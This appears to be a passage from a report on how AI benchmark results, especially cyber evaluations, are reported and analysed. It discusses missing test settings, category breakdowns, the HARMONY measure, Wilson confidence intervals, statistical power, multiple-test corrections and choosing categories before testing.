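Most public AI results lack basic information about the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of a few settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. Every result from an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, including the budget, which can change a cyber score by ten points or more.

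When developers and outside evaluators both reported results for the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average.

Readers can rarely check a score against a second source, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, scores differed by more than 5% in about half.

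These findings cover AI benchmarks in general, not cyber tests in particular. Some gaps may also come from the database's use of automatic tools to collect results, although Reuel and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to public reporting.

One database of benchmark results includes a level for categories, called "splits", between the benchmark and the scoring rule. Its creators give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, when the score refers to the advanced part of a 500-question version, as reported by one testing company. A cyber report could label its scores similarly, as in "NYU CTF Bench, 180-task version, web exploitation, pass@3".

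### Do breakdowns change the conclusions?

Two studies of general AI benchmarks found that breaking down results can change which model looks best and how much an overall score reveals.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with every question sorted by subject and skill. It reports results for 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

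Models with similar overall scores also differed more by subject than they did overall. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the median of the average gaps across subjects was 4.7 points.

The researchers tested the effect of the task mix by repeatedly drawing sets of 1,000 questions using four methods, two of which copied the subject mixes of existing tests. A model's accuracy typically varied by 3.4 points between the four methods, and by up to 5. When the researchers chose questions to suit a legal chatbot, a different model came first.

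None of these results is a case of Simpson's paradox, because when two models change order between science and sports, neither is better in every category. Some changes may be due to chance or to wrong labels, since the program that sorted the questions chose the right subject only 87% of the time. The study still supports reporting results by category, because a single score would not have shown which model was better in each subject.

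Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, asked when an overall score represents its parts well. They tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated a measure called HARMONY, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each category first gets a share

share ∝ (category's share of the questions) × e^(−((r − m) / b)²)

where r is the model's score in the category, m is its overall score, and b depends on how much the category scores typically vary. HARMONY is high when these shares are even. It falls when one category dominates the benchmark, or when a few categories have scores unusually far from the overall one.

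When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed very similar questions, scores stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. They recommend publishing HARMONY beside the overall score.

HARMONY would be a poor guide to most cyber suites, however. A model with success rates of 80%, 50% and 10% in three equally large categories has the same HARMONY, 0.96, as one with rates of 53%, 50% and 46%, because the b in its formula grows with the differences between categories. A reader would learn more from the model's lowest and highest category rates.

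### How uncertain are results in small categories?

Splitting a test suite into categories makes each result less precise. If a model solves 54 of 90 tasks (60%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the evaluator divides the suite into six categories of 15 tasks and the model solves 9 in one of them (also 60%), the interval for that category runs from about 36% to 80%.

These figures come from the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when there are few tasks:

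interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. The formula assumes one attempt per task, so using n = 45 for three attempts at each of 15 tasks would make the interval too narrow.

Categories with few tasks can also hide a reversal. Suppose New has a true success rate of 60% in each of six categories and Old has 50%, and each model attempts 15 different tasks per category. By chance, New will score below Old in at least one category about four times in five. A reader checking whether New is better in every category would then usually conclude that it isn't, even though its true success rate is higher in all six.

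If two models attempt separate sets of tasks, an evaluator needs nearly 400 tasks per model in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when one scores 60% and the other 50%. If the models attempt the same tasks and get different results on 22% of them, as in the earlier paired example, about 170 tasks per category are enough.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. ISED notes that if two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, there may be no statistical reason to think that one is better, because their intervals overlap. That may well be right for those scores. But suppose the scores were 83 and 89 on the same 100 tasks, and the higher-scoring model solved every task that the other did. The intervals would still overlap, yet if the models were equally good, all six tasks on which they differed would favour the same model only about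 3% of the time.

### When does a lead need a correction for multiple tests?

If an evaluator claims that New is better in *every* category, New's lead in each one should pass its own statistical test. No further correction for running several tests is needed. If the claim is false, New is not better in at least one category, and the evaluator will make the claim only if New wrongly passes the test for that category. With the usual 5% threshold, this happens at most 5% of the time.

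This standard is hard to meet. If New is better in six categories and each of six independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting its lead, all six will detect it only 26% of the time. Failing to show a lead in every category is therefore weak evidence that New isn't better in all six.

An evaluator who claims that New is better in *some* category risks a false positive. If the two models are equally good, six independent tests at a 5% threshold have a 26% chance of wrongly showing at least one lead for New. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each lead has to pass at 0.83% instead of 5%.

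BenchHub uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of claimed leads that are false. The evaluator sorts the p-values (the chance of a lead at least this large if the models were equally good) from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 2 × 5%/6, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that passes and accepts that lead and every lead with a smaller p-value. If the six p-values were 0.4%, 1.2%, 3%, 20%, 40% and 70%, the evaluator would accept the first two leads under this method but only the first under Bonferroni.

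### Who should choose the categories, and when?

Evaluators should fix the categories before testing any model, because the same results can support different stories. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 60 tasks. Both solve 20, neither solves another 20, A alone solves 12 and B alone solves 8, so A leads by 32 to 28. The remaining choice is how to sort the 20 tasks on which they differ:

| | Tasks that only A solved | Tasks that only B solved | Result |
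|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 2 | A leads in all three |
| Four categories | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | B leads in three of four |

When the models attempted different tasks, an analyst can even choose categories that reverse the overall result. Suppose A solved 60 of 100 tasks and B solved 50 of another 100. The analyst could label the tasks "standard" or "advanced" so that A solved 58 of 60 standard tasks and 2 of 40 advanced ones, while B solved 20 of 20 standard tasks and 30 of 80 advanced ones. B would then be better in both categories. The labels would need to look believable, but cyber tasks often involve several skills, so the analyst would have plenty of choice in how to label them.

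An evaluator can prevent this by publishing the categories and weights in advance, with each task assigned to one category by the main skill it requires. If tasks can belong to several categories, as questions can in BenchHub, the category counts don't add up to the total. It is best to merge very small categories before testing. Evaluators can still explore other ways of dividing the tasks afterwards if they say they chose them after seeing the results.

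Public commitments of this kind seem to be rare. None of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database had a link to a preregistered plan, although the database may have missed some. In Reflection AI's tests, Irregular supplied the difficulty ratings, so the developer at least did not choose them.

When categories are computer-generated, two models can be compared category by category only if the categories are the same for both. For most of their study, Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped questions by how similarly a given model responded to them. This suits their aim of checking whether one model's overall score is representative, but it would give each model in a comparison its own categories.

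### Is one headline number still useful?

A single overall score is still worth publishing. Policy officials told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to work through technical details and need a clear message. The BenchHub study criticizes overall scores but calls them vital for tracking progress.

A single overall score is also more precise than any category result because it uses all the tasks. If the evaluator chooses it in advance, it needs only one statistical test and leaves less room to pick out a flattering category afterwards.

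The best default for comparing two models is the score on shared tasks, with refusals counted the same way for both. If the models share too few tasks, a standardised rate is the better choice. A safety decision may need a different headline figure, such as the score in the weakest category. The evaluator should put the table of counts next to whichever figure they choose, so that anyone who sees New described as the weaker model can check whether it also did worse at web exploitation, binary analysis and reconnaissance.
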